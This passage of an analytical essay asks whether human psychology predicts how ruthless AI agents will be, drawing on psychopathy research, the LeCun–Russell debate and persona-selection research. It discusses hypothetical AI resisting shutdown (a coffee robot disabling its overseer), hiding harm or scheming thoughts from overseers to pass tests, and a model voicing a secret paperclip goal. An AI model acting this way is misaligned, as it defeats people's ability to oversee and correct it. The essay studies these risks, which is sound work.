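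People also differ in how much they care about others. Psychopathy is a personality with traits such as deceitfulness, shallow emotions and a lack of remorse. In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) combined 15 studies, with 11,497 adults in total, all outside prisons and clinics, and estimated that 4.5 per cent had psychopathy. The figure was 1.2 per cent in studies that used the PCL-R, a 20-item checklist that assessors complete from an interview and a person's records. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* cites rates of 6, 12 and 21 per cent in some studies and groups. The rate depends heavily on the threshold researchers choose, as one would expect if psychopathy is an extreme form of normal personality, which much of the research suggests.

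These figures are only a rough guide to how many people would pursue a goal ruthlessly. PCL-R scores depend considerably on whether a person has led a criminal life. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose account of psychopathy influenced the PCL-R, also listed failure to follow a life plan among the typical signs, and someone with that trait is a poor model for an AI that pursues a plan relentlessly.

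Still, some clever and successful people are callous. Intelligence is therefore compatible with ruthlessness, as well as with the restraint that kind people show, but we can't infer from this how common ruthlessness will be in AI. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes imagines an optimist who says that roughly 100 per cent of the minds we have ever seen, human or language model, are not ruthless sociopaths. One reader objected that most of history looks "suffused with ruthless sociopathy". If so, much of people's good behaviour must come from the laws and institutions that Barnett emphasised.

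Differences between people may be more informative about how to design AI. If people have very nearly the same brain, as Bostrom emphasises, then the difference between a tyrant and a contented gardener is small compared with the differences among all possible minds. An AI built on the same general plan as the human brain could end up anywhere between the two, so a developer could not rely on copying that plan to make an AI restrained.

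### The average person or the successful one

Developers want agents that succeed at hard tasks, so people who have gone through a similar selection, such as company founders or heads of government, may be a better comparison than the average person. There is some evidence that these people are more callous than average. Sanz-García and colleagues found higher rates of psychopathy in samples from organisations than among students or the general community. They also describe an online survey of 5,400 people in which chief executives and lawyers were among the ten British professions with the most psychopathic traits. Priests and chefs were also among the ten, so the list does not appear to rank professions by ruthless ambition.

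Even if managers are more callous than other people, callousness may not be what got them promoted. Anderson, Sharps and Soto (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, tested this more directly. In two studies, they measured people's personalities before they started work and their power in their organisations about 14 years later. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had no advantage in gaining power. According to Medical Xpress (2020), a science news site, the researchers concluded that these people's lack of cooperation cancelled any advantage they got from aggression. Anderson said the findings did not directly cover electoral politics, but he thought alliances mattered for power in every area of life.

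The two sets of findings may not conflict, because measures of psychopathy can also pick up fearlessness, confidence and charm, which may help a career even if picking fights does not. Anderson and colleagues' explanation depends on people needing others' help at work. An AI agent would face a similar penalty for ruthlessness if it needed willing help from people or from AI systems with other aims, but it might not if it could do all the work itself or pass it to copies of itself.

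Selection might also matter less than it seems. If 1.2 per cent of people were ruthless and they were five times as likely as others to reach the top, they would still make up only about 6 per cent of the people there. The typical powerful person would not be ruthless, but even a small minority matters for predicting the worst that could happen, since a single tyrant can do enormous harm. The choice of comparison group therefore depends on whether we are asking about typical AI agents or the most dangerous ones.

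### Differences between kinds of AI

Byrnes argues that AI algorithms differ from one another far more than people do. His examples include A*, which searches for routes through a network, the game-playing system MuZero, and language models. He says that expecting a future AI to resemble a language model because "both are AI" is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals. This is an equally good objection to citing either today's polite chatbots or an old game-playing program that cheated as evidence about every later system.

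It might also seem to count against Byrnes, who expects artificial superintelligence to be a ruthless sociopath unless someone invents a way to prevent it. He addresses this partly by limiting his claim to AI that could, for example, found a company and run it for years without help. He thinks a system can do impressive things either by imitating people or by consequentialist planning, which means searching for actions that will bring about a desired future, and that imitation won't take it far beyond what people already know. His prediction therefore depends on a way of choosing actions that he thinks all such systems will share, which is a much better basis for a general claim than the shared label "AI".

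The prediction depends on how strongly that shared feature is linked to ruthlessness. Byrnes believes that human brains also plan in this way, and that evolution gave people social instincts that keep most of them from being ruthless. On his account, then, an agent that plans this way may or may not be ruthless, so his forecast also assumes that developers will not find a working substitute for those instincts. One commenter thought it more than 50 per cent likely that training could give an AI a good character and maintain it as the system went on learning.

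The same test applies to other general claims. Omohundro wrote about advanced AI systems of any design, while some critics expect AI agents in general to be moderate. Either claim could be true, but only if the systems it covers share a feature that is enough to produce the predicted behaviour.

### Ten thousand people and ten thousand copies

Variety among people also protects them from one another. Suppose 1 per cent of people are ruthless and we pick 10,000 people independently. About 100 will be ruthless, almost always between 70 and 130. The other 9,900 or so can refuse to help them, report them or stop them.

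Now suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one AI model, and there is a 1 per cent chance that training has made this model ruthless. The expected number of ruthless copies is again 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. But if all the copies share the model's character, there is a 99 per cent chance that none is ruthless and a 1 per cent chance that all of them are, with no honest copies left to oppose them. The table also shows the result for ten different models with 1,000 copies each, if each model has a separate 1 per cent chance of being ruthless.

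| Population of 10,000 | Expected number ruthless | Chance that at least one is ruthless | Chance that all are ruthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people | 100 | practically 100% | practically 0% |
| Ten models, 1,000 copies each | 100 | about 9.6% | practically 0% |
| One model, 10,000 copies | 100 | 1% | 1% |

Which population is safest depends on how many ruthless agents it takes to cause a disaster. Copies of a single model are the safest if one ruthless agent is enough, because there will probably be none among them, but the most dangerous if it takes several thousand acting together. Using several models helps only to the extent that their faults are independent, and models trained on similar text by similar methods may well share some. One clear advantage of copying is that a test that exposes the fault in one copy exposes it in all of them, whereas an employer would have to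 screen 10,000 people one at a time.

The comparison simplifies both people and AI systems. People influence each other, and tyrants get a lot of help from people who are not ruthless themselves. Copies of a model receive different instructions and build up different histories, and one model can enact different personas. Suppose that a flawed model acts ruthlessly in only 30 per cent of situations. If the situations of 10,000 copies vary independently, about 3,000 copies would act ruthlessly, rather than all 10,000. But a single message to every copy could put them all in the same situation at once.

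### An experiment on choosing goals

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much copies differ in practice. It uses a game about brewing potions. On each turn, a player picks one of six potions as a goal and tries to make it by choosing ingredients in the right order. The player knows whether a potion needs two ingredients or four, but has to discover the recipe by trial and error. After some practice, players had 144 turns to pursue whichever potions they liked, followed by a surprise test on all six and two new ones. The human players got no reward for learning recipes, so they decided for themselves what was worth learning.

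The study compared 175 people with five language models, each of which played a text version 50 times. Four were general models, and the fifth, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments. The figures in brackets in the table are standard deviations in percentage points, which show how much individual people, or individual runs of a model, differed from one another.

| | Turns spent on two-ingredient potions | Turns on the same potion as the turn before | Correct answers on the six potions in the test |
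|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% (14) | 54% (18) | 64% (32) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% (17) | 53% (21) | 99% (3) |
| GPT-5 | 93% (24) | 93% (12) | 22% (11) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% (47) | 93% (13) | 16% (12) |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% (29) | 94% (8) | 19% (8) |
| Centaur | 63% (21) | 35% (12) | 17% (10) |

People tended to learn one recipe after another and then rehearse them in turn. GPT-5 usually found a recipe for an easy potion and kept making it. It succeeded on 87 per cent of its turns, compared with 40 per cent for people, but it had learned little else by the time of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose potions much as people did and learned nearly all the recipes. So the models differed from one another at least as much as they differed from people, which fits Byrnes's warning against generalising about AI. Asking some of them to reason step by step, or to act like the human participants, made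 only a limited difference.

The game had nothing at stake, so it provides no evidence about ruthlessness. The models are no longer the newest, but the researchers' conclusions held when they tested the later GPT-5.4 on the version of the game that people had played.

Molinaro and colleagues report little variability between runs of the same model. The test scores support this, since people's scores varied far more than any model's. But in choosing between easy and hard potions, every model varied more between runs than people varied from one another, and Claude varied more than three times as much as people did. Claude's variation probably came from the order in which the potions were listed. In all 50 runs, it most often chose the potion at the top of the list, and it rarely tried any other. The researchers had shuffled the potions into ten arrangements, so the top potion was presumably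 easy in some runs and hard in others. The variation was just as large when they reran Claude with a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers.

The copies of Claude shared one odd habit, and the arrangement of the list determined which potions it led them to choose. Someone who recorded only how hard those potions were might have concluded that the copies had more varied tastes than people. If 10,000 copies shared a more dangerous habit, they might also behave differently from one another for a while, but their differences would not provide the protection that 9,900 independent people do.

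## Whether design decides how an AI agent pursues its goals

Someone who wanted to know why copies of Claude kept choosing the potion at the top of the list would learn more from studying how Anthropic trained the model than from studying how people choose potions. Many writers on AI apply the same reasoning to ambition and restraint. They argue that human motives come from evolution and upbringing, whereas an AI agent's motives come from the objective its developers give it, how they train it and the conditions in which they run it. They conclude that, because the causes differ, facts about people tell us little about the agent, and we should study its design instead.

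This argument is a reason to examine an AI agent's design, but it doesn't predict how the agent will behave. Some people who accept it conclude that AI agents will be harmless unless somebody recklessly makes them dangerous, while others conclude that they will be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. The two groups disagree about what designers will ask for and how reliably training will produce it.

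### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Pinker gave a reassuring version of the argument in Popular Science's 2018 article *We're told to fear robots*. He says people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation. In humans, reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. A designed system could instead resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

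The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to rule. Orangutans are intelligent and live largely alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. The males of both species sometimes fight over females. LeCun and Zador infer that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. According to *The Selfish Machine*, optimists conclude from this that people might have to fear an evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy, but not one they built themselves.

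Animals such as elephants and orangutans do show that intelligence need not bring a love of power. But they evolved too, so if evolved motives are no guide to AI, peaceful elephants are no better a guide than violent primates. Orangutans also don't plan decades ahead. One that could work out that controlling a forest would secure its fruit for life might try to gain that control.

### A robot that fetches coffee

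The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun and Zador in a public online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a simple model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the person has a 5 per cent chance of switching it off on the way. The robot gets 0.95 on average if it ignores the person and 1 if it presses the button first, so it presses the button. It would do the same if the chance were one in a million, because nothing else in the model matters to it. Russell's point was that the robot would do this without any survival instinct, hatred or desire for power, as long as it could see that it can't fetch the coffee once somebody has switched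 it off.

LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He said cars without brakes would kill people too, but nobody builds them. Zador thought killing people was an unnatural solution, like solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. He argued that a robot of limited power would risk retaliation if it killed, and that an all-powerful one could protect its off switch in other ways, such as with a forcefield. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

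LeCun is right that a safeguard fixes the model. The robot leaves the button alone if the penalty for pressing it is more than 0.05. But a robot in a real kitchen could also lock the door, hide the switch or tell the person the switch was broken, and a penalty for pressing the button doesn't apply to any of these. Carlsmith makes the same point about an agent that finds a route it has no objection to.

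LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself after it has delivered the coffee. That is true, but it could still resist being switched off before then, and a task such as running a business has no natural end. His other suggestions didn't depend on the robot's motives. He said that even a very intelligent machine would be open to physical attack, and that a second machine built solely to stop it would win if it had similar computing resources.

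LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. To him, this showed that people can correct a bad objective. Russell said it proved his point, because a company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both lessons seem fair. But Facebook's system didn't plan to stop its engineers from changing it, so we can't infer from its history how easily people could correct an agent that did.

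Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who moderated the exchange, thought the disagreement depended on whether people can deal with differences between a machine's values and their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not. A later commentary, *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, often sides with Russell and Bengio but warns that the exchange may confuse newcomers. It does establish that a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown without any human-like drive, but not whether developers will build such machines.

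### AI as a domesticated animal

An essay from Human Progress about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, argues that AI systems probably will not become selfish. Its author compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, because developers decide which systems "reproduce" and select for friendliness, cooperation and obedience. He accepts that blind natural selection would produce selfish machines, but he doesn't think AI systems undergo it. He is responding to Dan Hendrycks, who believes that the race between AI companies already subjects AI systems to natural selection.

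The essay argues that talk of an AI's "goals" misleads people. Its example is a chess program that tries to win but doesn't resist when someone unplugs it one move before checkmate. The program doesn't resist because it searches only through moves on the board, and none of those moves can stop someone from unplugging it. Russell's robot and the chess robot that Omohundro imagined behave differently because their models of the world include the person and the switch. An agent that reads its owner's email and can run code is more like these robots than like the chess program.

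He recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and are always subject to new instructions. He also suggests a rule under which any resistance to shutdown would set the system's reward to zero. Let q be the chance that someone switches off a robot that doesn't resist, and d the chance that resistance is detected. If resistance always prevents the shutdown, a robot that doesn't resist gets an average reward of 1 − q, and one that resists gets 1 − d, so the rule deters resistance only when d is greater than q. When a shutdown is unlikely, even poor detection is enough. But if the robot learns that its owner is about to switch it off, q is close to 1, and the robot does better by resisting unless detection is almost certain.

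The other recommendation is better, because an agent that didn't count shutdown as a failure would have nothing to gain by preventing it. But it is hard to make sure training produces that goal and not one that merely looks like it.

Some optimists argue that because breeders also get rid of animals that bite, trained systems are unlikely to become fanatics that pursue one fixed goal whatever the consequences. An AI that runs a paint factory might gain from small offences that nobody notices, and perhaps from conquering the world, but anything in between would get it deleted. Training mostly makes small changes and keeps those that score better, so it should rarely take a system from small offences to conquest when everything in between fails. Fanatics also cope badly with change. If the factory's owner decided to replace the AI with a version that makes blue paint instead of red, an AI that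 wanted only red paint would have to fight immediately, even against terrible odds, and would probably lose. A less devoted AI would accept the new goal and the better hardware that came with it. This selection would work against the tendency to protect one's goals that Bostrom predicted.

The argument depends on AI improving gradually, on world takeover being hard, and on people punishing harm. But a dictator who trained an AI for war might reward harm, as might a company that benefited from its system's crimes. Even well-meaning developers can punish only the harm they notice, so they may select for AIs that hide harm as well as for AIs that behave well.

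Optimists answer that training is more likely to produce a simple rule against mass killing than one with an exception for killing everybody. However, the rule "avoid whatever gets you deleted" is also simple and fits the same training history, yet it permits a takeover that is certain to succeed. Carlsmith would call an aversion to killing "inhibition" and an aversion to deletion "failure aversion". We can't tell which one a system has by watching it while it is too weak to get away with anything.

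The essay's author acknowledges another limit to the comparison with domestic animals. They sometimes go feral, and AI systems that copied themselves and combined outside human control might do the same. He therefore thinks a ban on self-replicating AI is probably justified. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes a related warning from the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think AI capable of evolving could be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence.

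### Imitation or planning

Byrnes also starts from the design of AI systems but reaches the opposite forecast. His argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* depends on the claim that an AI can do impressive things only by planning or by imitating people. He reasons that an AI acting at random would practically never invent a new science, so something must explain how it finds actions that work, and he knows of no realistic explanation besides these two.

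Byrnes expects consequentialist planning to turn harmless-sounding aims into ruthless ones. "It is good if the human is happy" becomes a reason to do whatever makes the human's happiness most probable, including forcibly drugging them. "It is bad to lie" becomes "it is bad to get caught lying". He says people who built planning and reinforcement learning systems before language models became dominant know this from experience.

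An AI that imitates people learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does it. Byrnes believes that language models get nearly all their abilities this way during pretraining, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate mostly aren't.

He expects language models to continue to rely on imitation. If they do, he argues, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and somebody will eventually reach superintelligence by another method, based on planning. If somebody does get language models far beyond human knowledge, it will be by adding the full power of planning. In both cases, the superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone has found a way to prevent it.

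Byrnes supports his claim about the limits of imitation with a thought experiment. Humans developed language, science and industry without anybody giving them training data. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and doubts that they would make comparable progress. They would need to keep learning, which means choosing which new ideas to keep. Their mistakes would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right. To keep only what worked, they would need an objective to judge it by, and this objective would gradually replace human text as the source of their behaviour. For example, if every century added as much new training material as the original human text, that text would make up only 1 per cent of the total after 99 centuries.

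Several readers objected that an AI could combine imitation and planning. They said that people invent things by planning while their social instincts restrain them, so an AI that imitated the whole process might acquire both the planning and the restraint. One of them argued that if language models made less progress in the sealed world than people would, the models would be failing to imitate people, which is not a limit of imitation itself. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before or after a month of studying an abstract branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between, at least not in a way that would work for a subject nobody had invented yet. His claim is about what language models can learn to imitate, so it could prove false as models improve.

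Another reader suggested continuing to train the AI's character for as long as it kept learning. In the example above, if a tenth of each century's new material reinforced good character, that share would not shrink over time. However, a tenth of the training might not have a tenth of the influence, especially if the rest rewarded success by any means. The same reader doubted that there were only two possibilities, since people also learn a lot from surprising random observations, which involves neither imitation nor much planning.

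A reader also objected that a planner can't measure the world directly, so it maximises a score based on concepts it has learned, which could include loyalty or keeping promises. The same reader warned that a long enough search may find plans that score high for loyalty without being loyal. But a planner misled by its own scoring errors in this way would also fail at ordinary tasks, so developers would need to fix part of the problem just to make the system work.

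Byrnes's strongest evidence comes from older systems, and humans are a counterexample, since they plan without usually being ruthless. He credits this to their social instincts, so "by default" in his forecast means "until developers find something that has the same effect". He said he would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning from a random start, and got an agent that was not psychopathic, though he added that being confused is weaker than changing his mind. Naming such a result is still a more useful commitment than most people in this debate have made.

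### The price of a safe plan

Some pessimists think that how an agent chooses hardly matters, because the danger lies in the task. They believe that if we picked at random from all the plans that would achieve some superhuman feat, such as building a machine that copies human minds into computers, carrying out that plan would almost certainly kill everyone.

Suppose a company asks an agent to develop a vaccine. The best safe plan has an 80 per cent chance of success. An unsafe plan, which involves secretly infecting people to get data faster, has a 90 per cent chance. Choosing the safe plan therefore lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, a loss called the alignment tax. The size of this tax depends on the biology of the virus and the tools available, but the agent's way of choosing plans determines whether it accepts the loss.

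An agent that cares only about success takes the unsafe plan, while one that refuses to endanger people takes the safe plan. If an agent values success at 100 and also dislikes endangering people, it takes the safe plan when that dislike is worth more than 10. If better laboratory equipment raised the safe plan's chance of success to 89 per cent, a dislike worth slightly more than 1 would be enough. If no safe plan could work, only an agent willing to fail would be safe.

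A claim about "most successful plans" depends on how we count them. Treating all plans as equally likely, or giving more weight to short ones, already assumes something about how an agent chooses among them. Thorstad made a similar objection to counting possible goals.

Defenders of the claim can reply that we can sometimes predict very well by counting possibilities. If someone closes a door between two equal containers of gas, we can be confident that neither will hold more than 55 per cent of the particles, because hardly any arrangements are that uneven. A person could in principle sort the particles by opening and shutting the door at exactly the right moments, but nobody will do this by accident. If dangerous plans are as common as even arrangements of gas, an agent will avoid them only if something in its design filters them out very accurately.

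A check that screens out dangerous plans can need surprisingly high accuracy. Suppose 1,000 plans would succeed, 990 of them are dangerous, and developers build in a check that rejects 99 per cent of the dangerous plans and none of the safe ones. About ten dangerous plans and ten safe ones pass, so an agent that picks among them at random still chooses a dangerous plan about half the time. If the check misses only one dangerous plan in 1,000, this falls to about 9 per cent. But if the dangerous plans also work better, an agent that picks the most promising plan that passes will usually pick a dangerous one.

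So an agent's character still matters when a high proportion of plans are dangerous, but it has to be very reliable. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for superhuman tasks. For ordinary tasks, the added difficulty of avoiding dangerous plans is clearly manageable, since people develop vaccines without secretly infecting anyone.

### Whether developers choose an agent's goals

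LeCun expects AI systems to be much easier to control than people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, while people can only influence one another indirectly, through education and law. Direct modification would be a great advantage if the machine consulted a written objective before acting, as Russell's coffee robot in effect does. But reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce such a machine.

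A person who wants to teach a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat whenever it lifts its front paws. The treat changes the dog so that it lifts its paws more often, but it doesn't describe what the trainer wants. Reward in AI training similarly adjusts the network, and the finished network may pursue the reward, the purpose behind the reward or something else that happened to go along with both.

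Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one, and then competently pursues that goal in new conditions. Suppose a robot is trained to pick apples in an orchard where every apple is red. Picking apples and picking red things earn the same reward there, so training on more red apples wouldn't distinguish the two goals. If the robot has learned to pick red things, it might ignore green apples in another orchard and pick tomatoes in a garden.

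Researchers did train an agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. They rewarded it for opening chests, which was what they wanted, but during training keys were scarce and always worth having. The reward was faulty in the case of the robot that put a bucket over its head, but not in this one. Developers can therefore write a good reward and still get an agent with the wrong goal.

Pinker argues that stories in which an AI misunderstands its goals are self-refuting. They assume people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not extras that an engineer might forget to add.

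This is a good answer to stories in which the AI misunderstands, but not to misgeneralisation, because an agent may understand what its developers wanted and still want something else. Testing helps if the tests include green apples. But some differences in goals may show only when an agent has enough power to ignore people, and developers can't safely give it that power as a test. Some optimists add that an agent which acquires good goals early would have a reason to protect them during later training. This would be a case of instrumental convergence, and an agent with bad goals would have the same reason to protect those.

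Writers also disagree about which natural process is the best guide to how training produces goals. Many pessimists choose evolution, which selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants but produced people who want love, food and music, and who use contraception. If AI training is similar, it may produce capable agents that don't want what it selected for.

Others think a person's lifetime is a better comparison than evolution. Evolution shapes brains only indirectly, by selecting genes that build a brain with certain reward signals. The brain then learns from experience through many small changes. AI training also makes many small changes to one network, so on this view we should ask how human reward signals give rise to human values. The results look more encouraging, since most children grow up caring about other people. But people also grow up wanting more than the reward signal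 itself. Many adults, for example, would refuse to spend their lives connected to a machine that stimulated the brain's pleasure centres. So the lifetime comparison, too, suggests that a trained mind may end up with goals different from the signal that trained it.

The lifetime comparison seems closer to how AI training works, but it supports optimism less directly than it appears to. Byrnes accepts the comparison and is still alarmed, because AI developers normally write the reward function themselves and have no evolutionary process to find the signals that make people kind.

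One reader replied that the details might not matter. Humans faced pressure to seem like trustworthy allies, and as a result most people are not sociopaths, so similar pressure on AI should have a similar effect. Dishonest partners lead others to check more carefully, and eventually being sincere is easier than pretending. People overseeing AI would have further advantages, because they could observe everything it did, run experiments on it and perhaps read its internal workings.

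Byrnes answered that a clever, ruthless agent could copy any strategy that worked for an honest one, so rewarding good behaviour would not favour honesty. He also doubted that pretending takes much effort, since people switch easily between talking about a television character and talking about the actor. He expected that overseers who could read an AI's thoughts would find scheming. In his view, training the AI against what they found might teach it to hide its thoughts, and repeating the same training from scratch would give the same result.

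His answer is convincing if overseers can see only behaviour, which he says he is assuming, but it is weaker if they can see more. Developers with a reliable test for scheming could try other training methods instead of repeating the one that failed, and use the test only to judge the results. If they tried enough methods, though, they might eventually select one that fooled the test.

### Building in human self-regulation

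Developers can also choose to copy parts of human psychology, which makes facts about people relevant again. Muraven (2017), a psychologist who studies self-control, proposed this in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*. He starts from the observation that people rarely pursue one goal to the exclusion of everything else. Those who do, such as addicts, are usually considered ill.

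Muraven's design is a hierarchy of feedback loops. Each loop works like a thermostat, comparing the current state with a desired state and acting to reduce the difference. In people, a need for social connection might lead to the goal of making a friend, and then to texting someone. Developers would specify only the top goals, which should serve human welfare, and the agent would discover the rest through experience.

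These top goals should conflict. For example, an agent that wanted both to become more competent and to stay safe would take only limited risks to learn. The agent would also need regular feedback on its progress towards each goal, which Muraven thinks emotions provide in humans. This feedback should be hard to ignore or replace, so that the agent couldn't do the equivalent of taking drugs to feel successful.

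His most unusual proposal is goal fatigue. To concentrate on one goal, an agent has to suppress the others, and Muraven would make this suppression weaken with time. Suppose an agent's current goal has a strength of 10, while a rival goal starts at 6 and gains 1 for every hour the agent neglects it. After five hours, the rival reaches 11 and the agent switches, even if its work on the first goal is going well. Muraven believes that similar fatigue makes people stop working, playing video games or even taking heroin, at least for a while.

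Muraven bases this on research suggesting that self-control runs down with use. Researchers now dispute that effect because large replication attempts have had disappointing results. This weakens his account of people more than his design, since engineers could build fatigue into a machine whether or not humans have it. They would then have to test whether it worked, and human experience would be less help in predicting the result.

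Fatigue would stop an agent from checking the same 32 paperclips forever, but it wouldn't necessarily make the agent considerate. An agent that wanted paperclips, digits of pi and a tidy warehouse could get tired of each in turn without caring about people. Muraven claims that rival goals will correct a badly specified one in the long run. They can do so only if at least one of them gives the agent a reason to avoid the harm, and only if the agent hasn't already done something irreversible. An agent that keeps abandoning tasks also gets less done, so its owner may want to turn the fatigue off. Muraven would let the agent override it temporarily when a goal was important enough.

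Developers would also have to choose which human traits to copy. Muraven lists survival among the basic human goals, along with competence, social connection and having an effect on the world. He doesn't insist on giving a machine the same goals, and LeCun and the HAL essay would strongly advise against including survival. But human goals developed together, and it isn't clear that they would still balance one another if an engineer removed some of them. Fear of death can make people selfish, but it also makes them cautious and gives them a reason to keep the peace with their neighbours.

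## Language models trained on human writing

Developers who followed Muraven's design would choose which human traits to give an agent. Developers of language models copy people far less selectively, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people have written, including their promises, apologies, threats and lies. If a system's design consists partly of imitating people, some facts about people are also facts about its design, so it is hard to treat design and psychology as competing guides to its behavior.

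The test of shared causes still applies, but the result is less obvious than it was for hunger. A language model has no hormones, no childhood and no friends whose disapproval it could feel, but the people who wrote its training text had all of these, and they affected the writing. To continue a story about an honest clerk, a model has to portray the clerk's honesty accurately, whatever makes real clerks honest. So a model could reproduce human restraint without the human cause. It might not show the same restraint in situations that nobody has written about, or if further training rewards something else.

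### How a text predictor could acquire a character

The fullest account of how this might work is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which the paper calls the Assistant. The paper names several writers who discussed the idea earlier.

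One argument starts from the idea that good prediction requires some grasp of what characters want. In a short story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write before it had any post-training, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. By learning to predict stories like this, it learns about rivalry as well as kindness.

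To turn the predictor into an assistant, developers give it a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, and it continues the assistant's side. Post-training then reinforces helpful and accurate replies and discourages harmful ones. According to Marks and colleagues, each reinforced reply is also evidence about who the Assistant is, so training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have given that reply.

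A calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the model starts out 99 per cent sure that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer and gives a 1 per cent chance that it is a saboteur. Suppose also that a conscientious programmer would write dangerously insecure code without being asked 1 per cent of the time, and a saboteur 50 per cent of the time. After one example of such code, the probability of a saboteur is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34 per cent. After two examples it is about 96 per cent. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, and both characters would supply it 90 per cent of the time, the probability would stay at 1 per cent. Marks and colleagues think the evidence does not quite support treating training strictly as updating probabilities, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

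They also think that it can be misleading to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but that it is sensible to attribute them to the Assistant character, as one would to David or Linda. On this account, psychology applies to an AI assistant because its character is built from human writing, whether or not the network resembles a brain.

Some odd behaviour in language models is easy to explain as imitation of human writing. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Anthropic's *The persona selection model* mentions that Claude once told Anthropic employees it would deliver snacks to them in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. No developer would want to reward panic, so imitation is a more likely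 source.

However, some characters in human writing are AIs. Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the thought by giving the goal as making paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training gave Claude this goal. Stories about AI takeover have made paperclips the standard example of a bad goal, and the model apparently produced a plausible secret for an AI. The researchers also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. Human psychology would be a poor guide to a model that imitated a fictional AI such as HAL 9000.

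Other behaviour doesn't look like any character's. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to the author's limits, in the way that a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too. This is plausible for arithmetic, but the theory becomes hard to refute if human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and inhuman behaviour is dismissed as bad writing. The theory deserves more credit when it explains why two nearly identical kinds of training have different results. Some of the experiments below let us check whether it does.

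### Amodei's argument against the single-minded maximiser

A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the same picture in *The Adolescence of Technology* to argue against confident predictions of catastrophe. In the usual pessimistic case, as he describes it, developers train an AI to achieve many different things in many settings. Gaining power helps with most of them, so the AI comes either to want power for its own sake or to reason its way to seeking it in each new task. It then does the same in the real world.

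Amodei objects that this treats a vague argument about incentives as a proof. It assumes that the AI has one narrow goal and works out everything else from it. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complicated, because they pick up a vast range of human-like motives from pretraining. Post-training can teach a model how to carry out a task as well as what to achieve. A model that has learned to build websites the way programmers do may never consider seizing a data centre to finish one sooner, much as Carlsmith's sociopath never thinks of robbing his neighbour.

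Amodei is still pessimistic about human-like characters. His pessimism, which he calls more moderate, doesn't depend on a particular account of why AI would seek power. In his view, AI systems develop many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and focused, and some destructive. A model might take what it has read about ethics to an extreme and conclude that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or it might conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat every other player. It might also simply have a power-hungry personality, like people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything they could gain by it. In that case psychology would help us recognise the danger, but it wouldn't offer much reassurance.

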